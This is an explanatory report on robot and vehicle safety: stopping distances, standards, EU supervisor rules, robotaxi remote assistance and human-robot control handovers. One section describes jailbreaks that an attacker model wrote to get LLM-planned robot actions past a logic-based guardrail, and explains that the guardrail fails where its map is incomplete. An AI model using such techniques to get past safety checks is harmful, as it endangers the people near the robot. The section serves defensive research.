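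The calculation also assumes that the visitor stands still. If the visitor walks towards the cart at 1 m/s without noticing it, the two meet about two thirds of a second after the visitor enters a 1.6 m field, while the cart is still moving at 1.1 m/s. To stop before they meet, the cart would need a field of almost 3.4 m, because the visitor walks 1.8 m while the cart is stopping. Most people see a cart coming and stop or step aside, and designers rely on this to some extent. Doing so is less safe with patients who are confused or have poor sight.

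Lengthening the scanner's field does not protect someone who steps out of a door 1 m ahead of the cart. The scanner detects them at once, but the cart still hits them at just under 1.1 m/s. The only remedy is to drive more slowly past doors. The cart can stop within 0.94 m from 1.1 m/s, so the route software could set a 1.1 m/s limit wherever a door opens onto the corridor. Protection would then depend partly on the map, which is not safety-rated and may omit a door.

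### What the standards ask of this function

The main safety standard for such vehicles is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. The current edition, published in June 2023 (ISO, 2023), gives automated guided carts and autonomous mobile robots as examples of such trucks.

Fabrico describes the standard's practical test for detecting people. The tester places two cylinders in the vehicle's path, one upright and the other lying on the floor like a person who has fallen. One is 200 mm across and 600 mm long, the other 70 mm across and 400 mm long. The vehicle must stop before it touches either. A scanner at knee height would miss the cylinder on the floor, so manufacturers mount scanners low, where they miss obstacles above the beam, such as a table top or the raised forks of a forklift.

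The stop also has to work reliably for years. For this, ISO 3691-4 refers to ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. According to TÜV Rheinland, the level for each function follows from a list of hazards in an annex to ISO 3691-4. Fabrico says the level is often d.

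Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would stop the function from working when someone needed it. The probability must be below one in a million per hour at level d and below one in ten million at level e. If a hospital group has 100 carts that each run 5,000 hours a year, they run half a million hours in total, so at the upper limit of level d the group should expect one dangerous failure of the stopping function every two years. Such a failure injures someone only if a person is in the way before a self-test or a technician finds the fault.

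The performance level applies to the whole chain from the scanner to the brakes. If a manufacturer connects a level d scanner to the drive through a single ordinary relay, the whole function probably falls short of level d, because the relay may stick. Designers usually use two channels that check each other, so that one fault does not disable the stop.

A performance level describes how reliably a function does what its designer specified, but the specification may be wrong. If a technician sets the field to 1 m instead of 1.6 m, a level d scanner will trigger the stop too late even when it works without fault. The risk assessment and on-site tests address the choice of field length, the floor conditions and the heights at which people and loads stick out.

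The legal requirements linked to ISO 3691-4 are also changing. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An annex to the European version, printed in the Slovak Office of Standards, Metrology and Testing's *STN EN ISO 3691-4* (2024), relates the standard to the Machinery Directive of 2006. A regulation with new rules for autonomous machines will soon replace that directive. A new version of the standard, from ISO (2026), is still a draft.

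### What European law lets the human supervisor do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, covers delivery carts and warehouse vehicles. It excludes type-approved road vehicles, so it does not apply to driverless taxis. Annex III contains the safety requirements, and its chapter 3 deals with machines that move.

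The annex calls a mobile machine autonomous if it has a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions within its area of operation "without permanent interaction of an operator". The regulation's "supervisor", called the "human supervisor" here, is a person responsible for watching over such a machine. The "supervisory function" is the device that lets this person receive information and alerts from a distance and send the machine a limited set of orders. *Main changes between Annex I of machinery directive 2006/42/CE and Annex III* (2023), a list by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, shows that these definitions and most of the rules that depend on them are new.

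Section 3.2.4 limits the orders a human supervisor can give through a supervisory function, where one is relevant, to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. These orders are available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and while the protective devices are working. The machine must give the supervisor complete and accurate information about what it is doing and send an alert when it needs help. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

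A person in the control room can stop the hospital cart when a fire alarm goes off, restart it afterwards, or move it out of the emergency department's doorway into a side bay. They cannot restart a cart whose camera has failed, because they would not see who is standing in front of it. They also cannot switch off the scanner to push past an obstacle. Section 3.3 requires the control system of an autonomous machine to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a person orders an action remotely. If the person presses "start" while a visitor is in the protective field, the cart must stay where it is.

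The rule about an inactive supervisory function is harder to apply. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch the cart constantly, and another section requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. The sensible reading is that the connection must be live, but the person may be doing something else. However, some places in hospitals, including lifts, have no radio signal. Taken literally, the rule would stop a cart that loses its connection halfway through the lift door, which is not a safe state. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by letting the cart enter the lift only when the connection is good, or by installing a transmitter in the lift.

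Under Section 3.3.3, an autonomous machine must protect people while it travels, either by working in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or by carrying devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Both may be needed, depending on the risk assessment. A warehouse can fence off an aisle and let vehicles drive fast inside it, but a hospital cannot fence off its corridors, so a cart there needs a scanner.

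The rules are different for remote-controlled machines because a person, whom the regulation calls the "driver", directs their movement. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it receives no validation signal within a set time. It must also ignore signals from any control unit other than its own.

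If the cart is under remote control at 1.5 m/s and waits 0.5 seconds for a missing validation signal before it brakes, it covers 0.75 m during the wait and 1.125 m while braking, or almost 1.9 m without anyone in control. Section 3.3.3 requires obstacle detection only on autonomous machines, because the driver of a remote-controlled one is supposed to watch the path.

When the bed blocks the corridor, the human supervisor may move the cart into a side bay. Steering it past the bed with a joystick and on towards ward 4 is hard to describe as moving it to a safe position, so the person at the joystick is probably a driver. A cart used in both ways would then have to meet the rules for remote control as well as those for supervision. Who pays if the cart injures someone is a separate question, because the regulation sets conditions for selling and using machines.

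The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some older summaries give 14 January, the date before a 2023 correction. The latest amendment, which the European Union adopted in July 2026 as part of a wider change to its AI rules, keeps the date but requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery to Annex III. These must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. The new requirements would not affect a plain laser scanner that compares distances with an outline, but they could affect a camera that has learned to recognise people. If the camera also keeps changing its behaviour through machine learning, the regulation already puts it in a separate category for assessment.

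### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis also carry out orders, and the companies that run them employ people to help remotely. In *remote assistance*, the car sends a person a question and uses the answer, but keeps driving itself. Suppose a taxi comes up behind a lorry with its hazard lights on and cannot determine whether the lorry is parked or queuing. A remote assistant looks at the camera images and answers "parked". The car then plans a path around the lorry, and still brakes if a cyclist appears.

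Most public information about this comes from an inquiry by the US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His office's report describes assistants who give approvals or clarifications when the car meets a confusing situation, while the automated system remains responsible for driving. Waymo, the largest of the companies, told Congress that its assistants do not "directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The assistants work from four centres, two in the United States and two in the Philippines. Only a separate US team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

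In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they take no breaks. They therefore cannot watch every car as it drives, so the car itself must stop for pedestrians.

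Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla acknowledged that its remote workers occasionally drive cars at up to 10 mph (4.5 m/s), as techyes reported in *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). Tesla calls this a last resort, and most of its taxis still had a safety driver in the passenger seat. Waymo's staff can at most send a prompt that makes the car move at 2 mph (0.9 m/s). A Tesla worker who drives a car remotely is taking a turn at driving rather than giving the car an order, so the delay on the link becomes critical. A half-second delay hardly matters for advice to a car that drives itself, but a remotely driven car at 10 mph travels 2.2 m in that time.

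Senator Markey's office found that the delay varied between companies and that each set its own limit. All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office doubts this because of the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation into an incident with a Waymo car.

A car can reject advice that conflicts with its measurements, such as "go ahead" when there is a wall in front of it. But it asks for help when it cannot interpret a scene, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. If the assistant wrongly says that a closed lane is open, the collision check also passes because the lane is empty. The assistant's answer is then a safety-critical input with no second check.

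### What an obstacle detector misses

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety". A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them.

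The department's order covers only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company's cars had used freeways in five areas before the pause, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was Waymo's second such pause of the year. The order came five months after a recall of nearly 3,800 cars, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

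An obstacle detector can register a closed lane as free space, since the lane is often empty for hundreds of metres and the gaps between the cones may be wide enough for a car. Under the √(2*ad*) rule, that free distance permits a high speed. The space beside a patrol car in a traffic break is also free. Recognising the danger in either case requires knowing what the cones or the patrol car mean. Workers who expect no traffic may step into the closed lane when a car at freeway speed is already too close to stop, and there may be a trench further on.

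Besides detecting obstacles, Waymo's cars run software that is meant to recognise cones and signs. If that software misreads a road closure, the collision check underneath cannot correct the error, because the car is not about to hit anything.

The cars are also good at avoiding collisions. An independent study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The cars can have a low crash rate and still drive through work zones, because the rate does not count a car that does so without hitting anyone. If they did this often enough, the crash rate might later rise.

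Hospitals have closures of the same kind. When a cleaner puts a yellow sign at the edge of a wet floor, the cart's scanner detects a narrow object with plenty of room beside it. The cart drives around the sign and onto the wet floor, where its brakes can no longer deliver the 1 m/s² deceleration used to set the length of the protective field. When a nurse tapes off a corridor because of an infection, the tape is at waist height, above the plane of the scanner. Both closures need to be entered in a form that the cart's planner can use, and something has to check that the planned route stays out of the closed areas.

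### Checking a plan before the robot moves

Checks of this kind matter more now that some robots get their plans from a language model. Instead of tapping "ward 4", the nurse can type "take the samples to whoever is on duty in the lab and come back past the pharmacy", and the model turns the sentence into a list of steps. This is more flexible than a menu, but the model may misinterpret the sentence, and people can sometimes word a request so that the model produces a plan it should refuse. Such a request is called a *jailbreak*.

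*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes a guardrail that checks the plans of a language model controlling a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot. The guardrail starts with general rules that people have written in ordinary language and the robot's map, which is a network of places the robot can go and objects it can inspect. While the robot is operating, the guardrail uses the map to translate the rules into precise conditions for that particular building. It rejects the model's plan if any step violates one of these conditions.

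The conditions are in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". On the hospital cart, a check like this could work as follows:

1. The hospital's rule is "do not enter areas with infectious patients".
2. The map lists ward 7 as an isolation ward, so the guardrail writes the condition "always not (go to ward 7)".
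3. The language model proposes the plan "go to corridor B, go to ward 7, go to ward 4", because that is the shortest way.
4. The second step violates the condition, so the guardrail rejects the plan and the cart doesn't move.

"Until" can express rules about order. If the cart must not pass through the public lobby while it carries medicines, the condition is "not (go to lobby) until (medicines delivered)". A plan that visits the pharmacy, the ward and then the lobby meets this condition, but would fail if it visited the lobby before the ward. Once the conditions are written down, checking a plan against them is mechanical, so the wording of the request cannot change the result.

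In tests, a second language model wrote jailbreaks to get past the guardrail. In one version, this attacker received an explanation of how the guardrail works and feedback on whether its last attempt had failed. In a harder version, it also received the guardrail's map. With the guardrail, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%, and the robot still carried out safe plans as well as before.

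The attacker is instructed to steer the robot towards parts of the map that the guardrail has not flagged, because inventing a different fictional story will not get past the guardrail, though such stories are a common way to fool a language model. So the guardrail can still fail if its map is incomplete or its translation of the rules is wrong. If nobody has marked ward 7 as an isolation ward, the guardrail has no condition about ward 7, and the plan passes. The same would happen with a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. A hospital that wanted to use such a check to keep a cart away from wet floors and taped-off corridors would need a way for the cleaner or the nurse to enter them on the map, and the cart would have to recheck its plan after every change.

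The plan check fails in up to 2.5% of deliberate attacks, while performance level d requires the scanner to have a failure rate of no more than one in a million per hour. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first is per attack and the second is per hour of operation. But nobody would accept a scanner that missed one visitor in forty, so a plan check can only supplement the scanner.

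*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes the same combination in general terms. A "decision gate" checks plans, and an "action gate" checks movements while the robot carries them out. How much each gate can do depends on what the learned model produces. In one example, a warehouse robot uses learned models only to recognise objects, and conventional software plans its movements. The decision gate is optional for this robot and mainly stops it from basing a plan on an uncertain identification. The action gate enforces collision limits even if the robot misidentifies an object.

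The decision gate has much less to check in some newer robots, which use a single model to turn camera images and a spoken instruction directly into motor commands. The model doesn't write down a plan, so the gate has no list of steps to compare with its rules. It can still use signs that the model is uncertain. In the paper's example, an arm has to pick up a red cup next to a glass vase on a cluttered table, and the model may rate several objects as about equally likely to be the cup. But a delivery cart built this way might show little uncertainty about its route through the isolation ward, and a check based on uncertainty would let it go in.

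## In turn-taking, who decides when control changes hands, and what protects the handover?

When a bed blocks the corridor, the hospital cart sends a request to the control room, and an operator accepts it by picking up the joystick. Other designs let only the operator switch between joystick and autonomous driving, or let only the robot switch, so that the operator drives whenever the software assigns them the joystick. Researchers call a design *mixed initiative* if either side can switch at any time.

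Under each rule, someone or something has to detect that the current driver is doing badly. If only the operator can switch, a lost cart waits until the operator looks at the screen. If only the robot can switch, an operator who sees the cart heading for a taped-off corridor can at most press a stop button. Mixed initiative covers both cases, but the operator and the software may disagree about who should drive. The safety supervisor comes after the switch under every rule.

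### What operators gain from a switch

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, compared joystick driving, autonomous driving and letting the operator switch between the two. Participants drove a small simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 m maze and back, using only a camera picture and a map. In autonomous mode, they clicked a point on the map and the robot drove there.

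In one part of the maze, the experimenters added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made the robot worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another part, they distracted the operator with ten cards, each showing a pair of three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the two shapes were identical. The card task had priority over driving. Each participant drove in all three modes, in varying order, and 23 of the 24 produced usable data.

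With the switch, the trip took 413.6 seconds on average, against 429.6 with the joystick alone and 483.9 in autonomous mode. That was only 4% less time than with the joystick, but collisions fell from 2.43 per run to 0.57. Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were trying to drive and do the cards at once, and the switch let them leave the driving to the robot. Participants found switching more work than autonomous mode but less than the joystick. Many liked it best because it was more fun.

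The experiment favoured switching because one of the two drivers, the operator or the robot, was always unimpaired. In a real building, both can be impaired at once, for example if the operator's phone rings while the scanner is failing to detect a glass door. The participants had also trained until they could finish an obstacle course in every mode without a collision. The result therefore applies to trained operators who can switch to an unimpaired driver.

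### A switcher that measures progress

An operator absorbed in another task may not think of pressing the button. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, therefore built software that can switch as well. It works in five steps:

1. A second route planner, the "expert", calculates the shortest path to the destination and the forward speed *s*<sub>E</sub> that the robot should have at this moment. It uses only the stored map, without any obstacles the robot has found since, so its speed is an optimistic upper limit.
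2. The switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed *s*<sub>R</sub>, which gives the error *e*<sub>t</sub> = *s*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>.
3. It smooths the error with a running average, *E*<sub>t</sub> = 0.06*e*<sub>t</sub> + 0.94*E*<sub>t−1</sub>, so that a brief hesitation hardly counts and a long delay adds up.
4. It classes the smoothed error as small, medium or large. "Large" begins at around 0.07 m/s.
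5. If the error is large and the robot isn't reversing, it switches to the other driver, whichever that is. It then restarts the average and makes no further switch for a couple of seconds.

The robot's top speed is 0.4 m/s, but its acceleration limits cap the error at 0.1 m/s. An idle robot has this maximum error at every reading. Starting from zero, the smoothed error passes 0.07 m/s after 20 readings.

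Chiou and colleagues derived the figures 0.06 and 0.07 by replaying the recorded runs of the 2016 experiment through the software. They looked for the values that best reproduced the operators' own switches, with a penalty for every switch that no operator had made. A first version with a fixed threshold still switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version uses overlapping categories instead, and does not switch control while the robot is reversing, because the operator is probably getting it out of a corner.

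This switcher measures progress, not safety. A robot that drives towards a visitor at the expert's speed has an error of zero. Suppose the hospital cart used the same method and its scanner correctly stopped it for somebody standing in the corridor. The cart would only need to wait. But the expert has no data on the visitor and would still output a higher speed, so the switcher would soon pass control to an operator who may be busy elsewhere.

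The error also doesn't show why the robot is slow. The method assumes that the other driver is willing to take over and able to do better.

### Good results in simulation, weaker ones on a real robot

For the first test, 16 of the earlier participants returned to the same simulated maze after seven months. They drove once with robot-only switching and once with mixed initiative, and Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with the participants' earlier runs under operator-only switching.

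In the second test, 12 people drove a real robot through a corridor and offices at the University of Birmingham, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for living and dead victims. After each office, they sketched their finds on a floor plan. A box that wasn't on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

The table gives the averages per run. Workload is the score on a NASA questionnaire, where higher means harder.

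| Experiment | Who can switch | Time (s) | Collisions | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, simulated, 23 people | Nobody, joystick only | 429.6 | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| | Nobody, autonomous only | 483.9 | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| | Operator | 413.6 | 0.57 | 41.4 |
| Follow-up, simulated, 16 people | Operator (earlier runs) | 418.5 | 0.63 | 43.6 |
| | Robot | 392.3 | 0.81 | 28.9 |
| | Either | 374.2 | 0.38 | 33.2 |
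| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody, joystick only | 366.3 | 0.25 | 38.9 |
| | Operator | 327.9 | 0.08 | 25.9 |
| | Either | 349.5 | 0.08 | 29.9 |

In simulation, mixed initiative was 44 seconds faster than operator-only switching. But the participants had driven this maze before, and the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none at all for four of the 16 participants. Its switches can hardly account for the whole gain, and Chiou and colleagues name learning as a possible cause. They also suggest that people did better on the cards because they trusted the software to take over if they neglected the robot.

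The robot-only runs are more informative about the software, because the participants couldn't switch. The software switched about three times per run, where operators had switched ten times, and the runs were still faster. Practice may have helped here too, but many of the operators' switches were probably unnecessary.

On the real robot, every participant drove in all three modes within the same study, so practice affects the comparison less. Operator-only switching was clearly faster than the joystick alone. Mixed initiative was in between and not significantly different statistically from either, but 12 people are too few to rule out a difference.

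### Conflict for control

With the real robot, control switched 9.1 times per run when only the operators could switch it, and 15.1 times under mixed initiative, when the software could too. The software made 3.4 of those 15.1 switches, so the operators made about 11.7, which is 2.6 more than before. This is consistent with operators reversing most of the software's switches. Chiou and colleagues use the term *conflict for control* for this pattern, in which the person and the software keep taking the robot back from each other.

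In one typical case, an operator had sent the robot to the middle of an office, then drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The expert's destination was still the middle of the office, so the error grew and the software switched to autonomous driving. The operator hadn't finished, so they switched back. The same happened to operators squeezing past the box in the doorway. Runs in which the software switched modes more often took longer, but that may be because it intervened more often with weaker drivers.

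The pause of a couple of seconds after each switch didn't prevent this, because a conflict for control lasts as long as the operator wants to read the sign. A longer pause would only make the switches less frequent.

On the hospital cart, such a conflict could endanger someone. Suppose the operator has steered up to the bed and waits while a porter pulls it aside. The error grows while the cart stands still, so the software takes over and sets off for ward 4, with only the scanner to protect the porter in the gap.

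### Adding the operator's attention and intention

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, gave the switcher two more inputs. A webcam follows the operator's head to estimate whether they are looking at the screen. A second program estimates which destination the operator is heading for, from the robot's direction and its distance to each candidate, and so whether the operator is exploring something of interest. The rules have a fixed order, and the first one that applies determines the outcome:

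1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, nothing changes.
2. If the operator is looking away in joystick mode, the robot takes over, unless it is standing still at something the operator was exploring.
3. If the operator is exploring with the joystick, the operator keeps control.
4. In all other cases, the older rules about error and reversing apply.

Thirteen people tried the old and new versions at a simulated disaster site with two areas to explore. The experimenters counted 9.9 conflicts per run with the old version and 4.8 with the new one, and the participants' own counts fell from 9.0 to 3.9. Collisions fell from 1.23 per run to 0.23. Panagopoulos and colleagues report a p-value of 0.23 for the collisions, which would not be significant, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.023, so the reported value is probably a misprint. Completion time and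 workload hardly changed.

The improvement is large, but 4.8 conflicts in a run of four and a half minutes is still about one a minute. The comparison is also with the older switcher, on a task with a lot of exploring, where that switcher is weakest. Nobody drove with operator-only switching, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixed initiative is better than giving a trained operator a button. It had not been better on the real robot in Birmingham.

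Another way to avoid conflicts is to do without switching. In *Sharing but Not Caring*, Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) let users of a telepresence robot influence its path while it kept driving itself, and compared this with switching between direct and automatic control. In two studies with 20 people each, the shared method was about as efficient as switching but did not significantly reduce the workload. Switching may therefore not be much of a burden when only the user does it.

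### Giving the operator the last word

A designer can also settle conflicts by ranking the operator above the robot. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) describes a model in which an operator who is driving keeps control until both sides agree to a handover. When the robot is driving, the operator can override it without its agreement. Under this rule, the software could not have taken the joystick from somebody who was reading a hazard sign.

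The model also gives a condition for when an override is worthwhile. Taking over requires some effort *h* from the operator and succeeds only with probability *p*, which is lower for an operator who is tired or trusts the robot too much. The expected gain is *p* times the benefit of having the person drive, so that benefit must be at least *h*/*p*. Suppose the effort of taking over the cart is equivalent to a ten-second delay. An alert operator with *p* = 0.9 should then take over if having the person drive would save at least about 11 seconds, and a tired one with *p* = 0.5 if it would save at least 20.

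In an altitude-control task for a quadrotor drone, this method had lower costs than leaving either side in control throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan leave fitting *p* to real operators for future work, so the numbers are still far from a setting an engineer could use.

The rule of mutual agreement fails if the operator faints with the joystick pushed forward, because an unconscious operator can't agree to hand over control. The hierarchical switcher would probably take over, since the operator's head would turn away from the screen. Auto GCAS took control of the F-16 without the unconscious student's consent. A robot that gives the operator the final decision about who drives therefore needs a supervisor that can at least stop the robot without the operator's consent.

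### Handing a car back to its driver

In cars, the difficult handover is from machine to person. Researchers usually study it by having volunteers read or watch something while a simulated car drives itself, until a request to take over sounds. They measure how long the volunteers take to put their hands on the wheel and to first steer or brake deliberately. They also assess how well the volunteers drive afterwards, because someone can grab the wheel at once without knowing what is in the next lane.

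The time an operator needs to return to driving varies between people and situations. Panagopoulos and colleagues note that long involvement in another task, stress and physical fatigue may all lengthen it. A warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others, so a system also needs a plan for a driver who doesn't respond.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out such a plan for automated lane keeping. These systems drive the car within its lane on motorway-type roads, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier separates the two directions. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The driver may do other things but must be available. The car checks that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and checks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements,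 within the last 30 seconds. If they are missing, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds at most it tells the driver to take over.

The regulation calls this request a *transition demand*. The car also issues one when it reaches the limits of what it can handle, for instance at roadworks or in bad weather. The sequence is then as follows:

- **At the start**, the car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and turns off any film or game on its own displays. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it mustn't stop unless the situation requires it.
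- **After 4 seconds at the latest**, the warning becomes more insistent and, in a moving car, includes a vibration or a similar physical signal.
- **After 10 seconds at the earliest**, if the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in its own lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere better such as the hard shoulder.
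- **Afterwards**, it stays there until a person drives it away, and the driver cannot reactivate the system without restarting the car.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². For a mapped event, such as the motorway exit, the takeover demand must therefore come more than half a kilometre ahead so that the car can stop before reaching it. A driver who needs 12 seconds will find the car already braking but can still take over.

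The system has to respond by itself to sudden obstacles, such as a lorry braking hard ahead or another car cutting in, even while a transition demand is running. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, without waiting the ten seconds.

The regulation also specifies when the driver counts as being in control. During a transition demand, the system may switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel, but only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead. Firm steering can also switch it off, with a threshold so that a knee against the wheel has no effect. The car may weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision, such as when a driver wakes suddenly and steers towards a lorry. The car must record these exchanges, which matters if there is later a dispute about who was driving.

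These rules are becoming one of two routes to approval. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that they carry the number 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new regulation.

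### Eight seconds in a hospital corridor

Suppose the operator in the control room needs eight seconds to take over the cart: two to notice the request, four to work out from the camera picture where the cart is and what is in its way, and two to grip the joystick and make the first sensible movement. In that time the cart travels 12 m at 1.5 m/s, or 4 m at 0.5 m/s.

The scanner still stops the cart for visitors during those eight seconds. But the cart usually requests help because its software can no longer handle the situation, and the scanner doesn't compensate for that failure. If the software has lost track of the cart's position, the 12 m it travels may take it under the tape and into the isolation ward.

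The supervisor should therefore slow or stop the cart before the handover. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s takes one second and 1 m, and the remaining seven seconds add 3.5 m, so the cart travels 4.5 m instead of 12 m. Braking to a stop takes only 1.125 m. This delays the delivery by a few seconds.

The UN regulation has the opposite rule for cars, which may not simply stop during the transition. A stationary car on a motorway is an obstacle to traffic moving at 130 km/h. A cart in a corridor has no comparable traffic behind it, so it can stop except in places such as lifts and the emergency department doorway, which it should clear first if its software still can.

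If the cart detects the obstacle from far enough away, it can hand over control while moving, following the UN rule for events known in advance. It has to send the request early enough to stop in time if nobody answers. At 1.5 m/s, the cart travels 12 m in the eight seconds and needs almost 1.6 m to stop, so it must send the request at least 13.6 m before the bed. At 0.5 m/s, 4.3 m is enough.

### What the supervisor does in the gap

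A handover is most dangerous when each side assumes that the other is driving. To prevent this, the side in control has to keep it until the other confirms. On the cart, the supervisor could enforce this as follows:

1. The cart slows or stops and sends its request, with the reason. The software keeps control.
2. The operator accepts with a deliberate action, such as holding down a button for a second.
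3. Besides the video link and the speed, the supervisor checks that the joystick is centred, because a joystick already pushed forward would make the cart jump off at the moment of transfer. If a check fails, it refuses the transfer and the operator's screen shows why.
4. Control passes in a single step, and from then on the motors receive only the operator's commands.
5. If nobody accepts within ten seconds, the cart goes to a safe state. It drives to the nearest side bay if the software can still find the way, or else stands where it is, and sends the request to another operator.

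The return to autonomous driving needs the same care, so the software should confirm that it has a reliable position and a clear path before the operator lets go. The Birmingham switchers check neither. If an operator looked away in the part of the maze with the noisy scanner, the hierarchical version would give control to a robot that could barely locate itself. Both versions can also choose only between the operator and the software. When neither is fit to drive, the supervisor needs a third option, which for the cart is to stand still.

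Confirmation should apply only to commands that make the robot move. If the operator sees on the camera that a patient has fallen beside the cart, the stop button has to work immediately, whoever is driving. The UN regulation has similar rules for the pedals. A driver overrides the system by braking harder than it does, unless that braking would cause a collision. Pressing the accelerator must not make the car break the regulation's safety requirements.

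Software that has crashed or lost its sensors also cannot keep control until the other side confirms, so the backup controller has to brake at once. It has to do the same if the video link fails while the operator is driving. The software may then drive on only after the cart has stopped and the software has passed the checks for a normal handover.

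## How does a filter correct an operator's commands without taking over?

When a porter drives the hospital cart with a lever, or the operator steers it past a bed from the control room, that person commands it continuously. The automatic system often produces its own command, and the motors can follow only one. Designers use three rules to resolve this conflict. *Blending* takes a weighted average of the two commands. *Switching* follows the operator until the robot is about to become unsafe, then follows the automatic system. *Constrained correction*, the rule a safety filter uses, determines which commands are currently safe and follows the one nearest to the operator's.

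### Why the average of two safe commands can be unsafe

Suppose a visitor stands 2 m ahead of the cart, in the middle of a corridor 2.4 m wide. The cart is 60 cm wide and the visitor 50 cm, so the cart's centre has to pass at least 55 cm from the visitor's centre. The porter steers 20 degrees to the left, which moves the cart 73 cm sideways by the time it reaches the visitor and still leaves room at the wall. The automatic system has chosen 20 degrees to the right, which is equally safe, but averaging the two commands would send the cart straight ahead into the visitor.

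Unequal weights prevent the collision only if one of the two commands has almost 90% of the weight. If the porter's command has 70%, the cart steers 8 degrees to the left, moves 28 cm sideways and still hits the visitor. The safe steering angles form two separate ranges, and an average can fall into the gap between them. In mathematical terms, the set of safe angles is not *convex*, which means that it does not contain every average of its members.

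*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this failure for robots in cluttered scenes, and notes that linear blending is still one of the most widely used methods. Some designers add a virtual force that pushes the robot away from obstacles, but a strong command can outweigh it. Predicting when a blend will go wrong can also be very hard, according to *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016). On the cart, blending would work well as long as the porter and the machine chose the same side.

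Part of the cause is the order of the calculation. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that in linear blending the machine chooses its best command without considering the operator's, and the two are averaged afterwards. If the machine had taken the porter's left turn into account, it could have planned a path on the left too.

Some commands cannot be averaged. If a person steering a wheelchair on a grid chooses "up" and the machine chooses "right", no move lies between them. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) blends probabilities instead, so the wheelchair goes up with some probability and otherwise goes right. It treats switching as a special case of blending in which one side gets all the weight.

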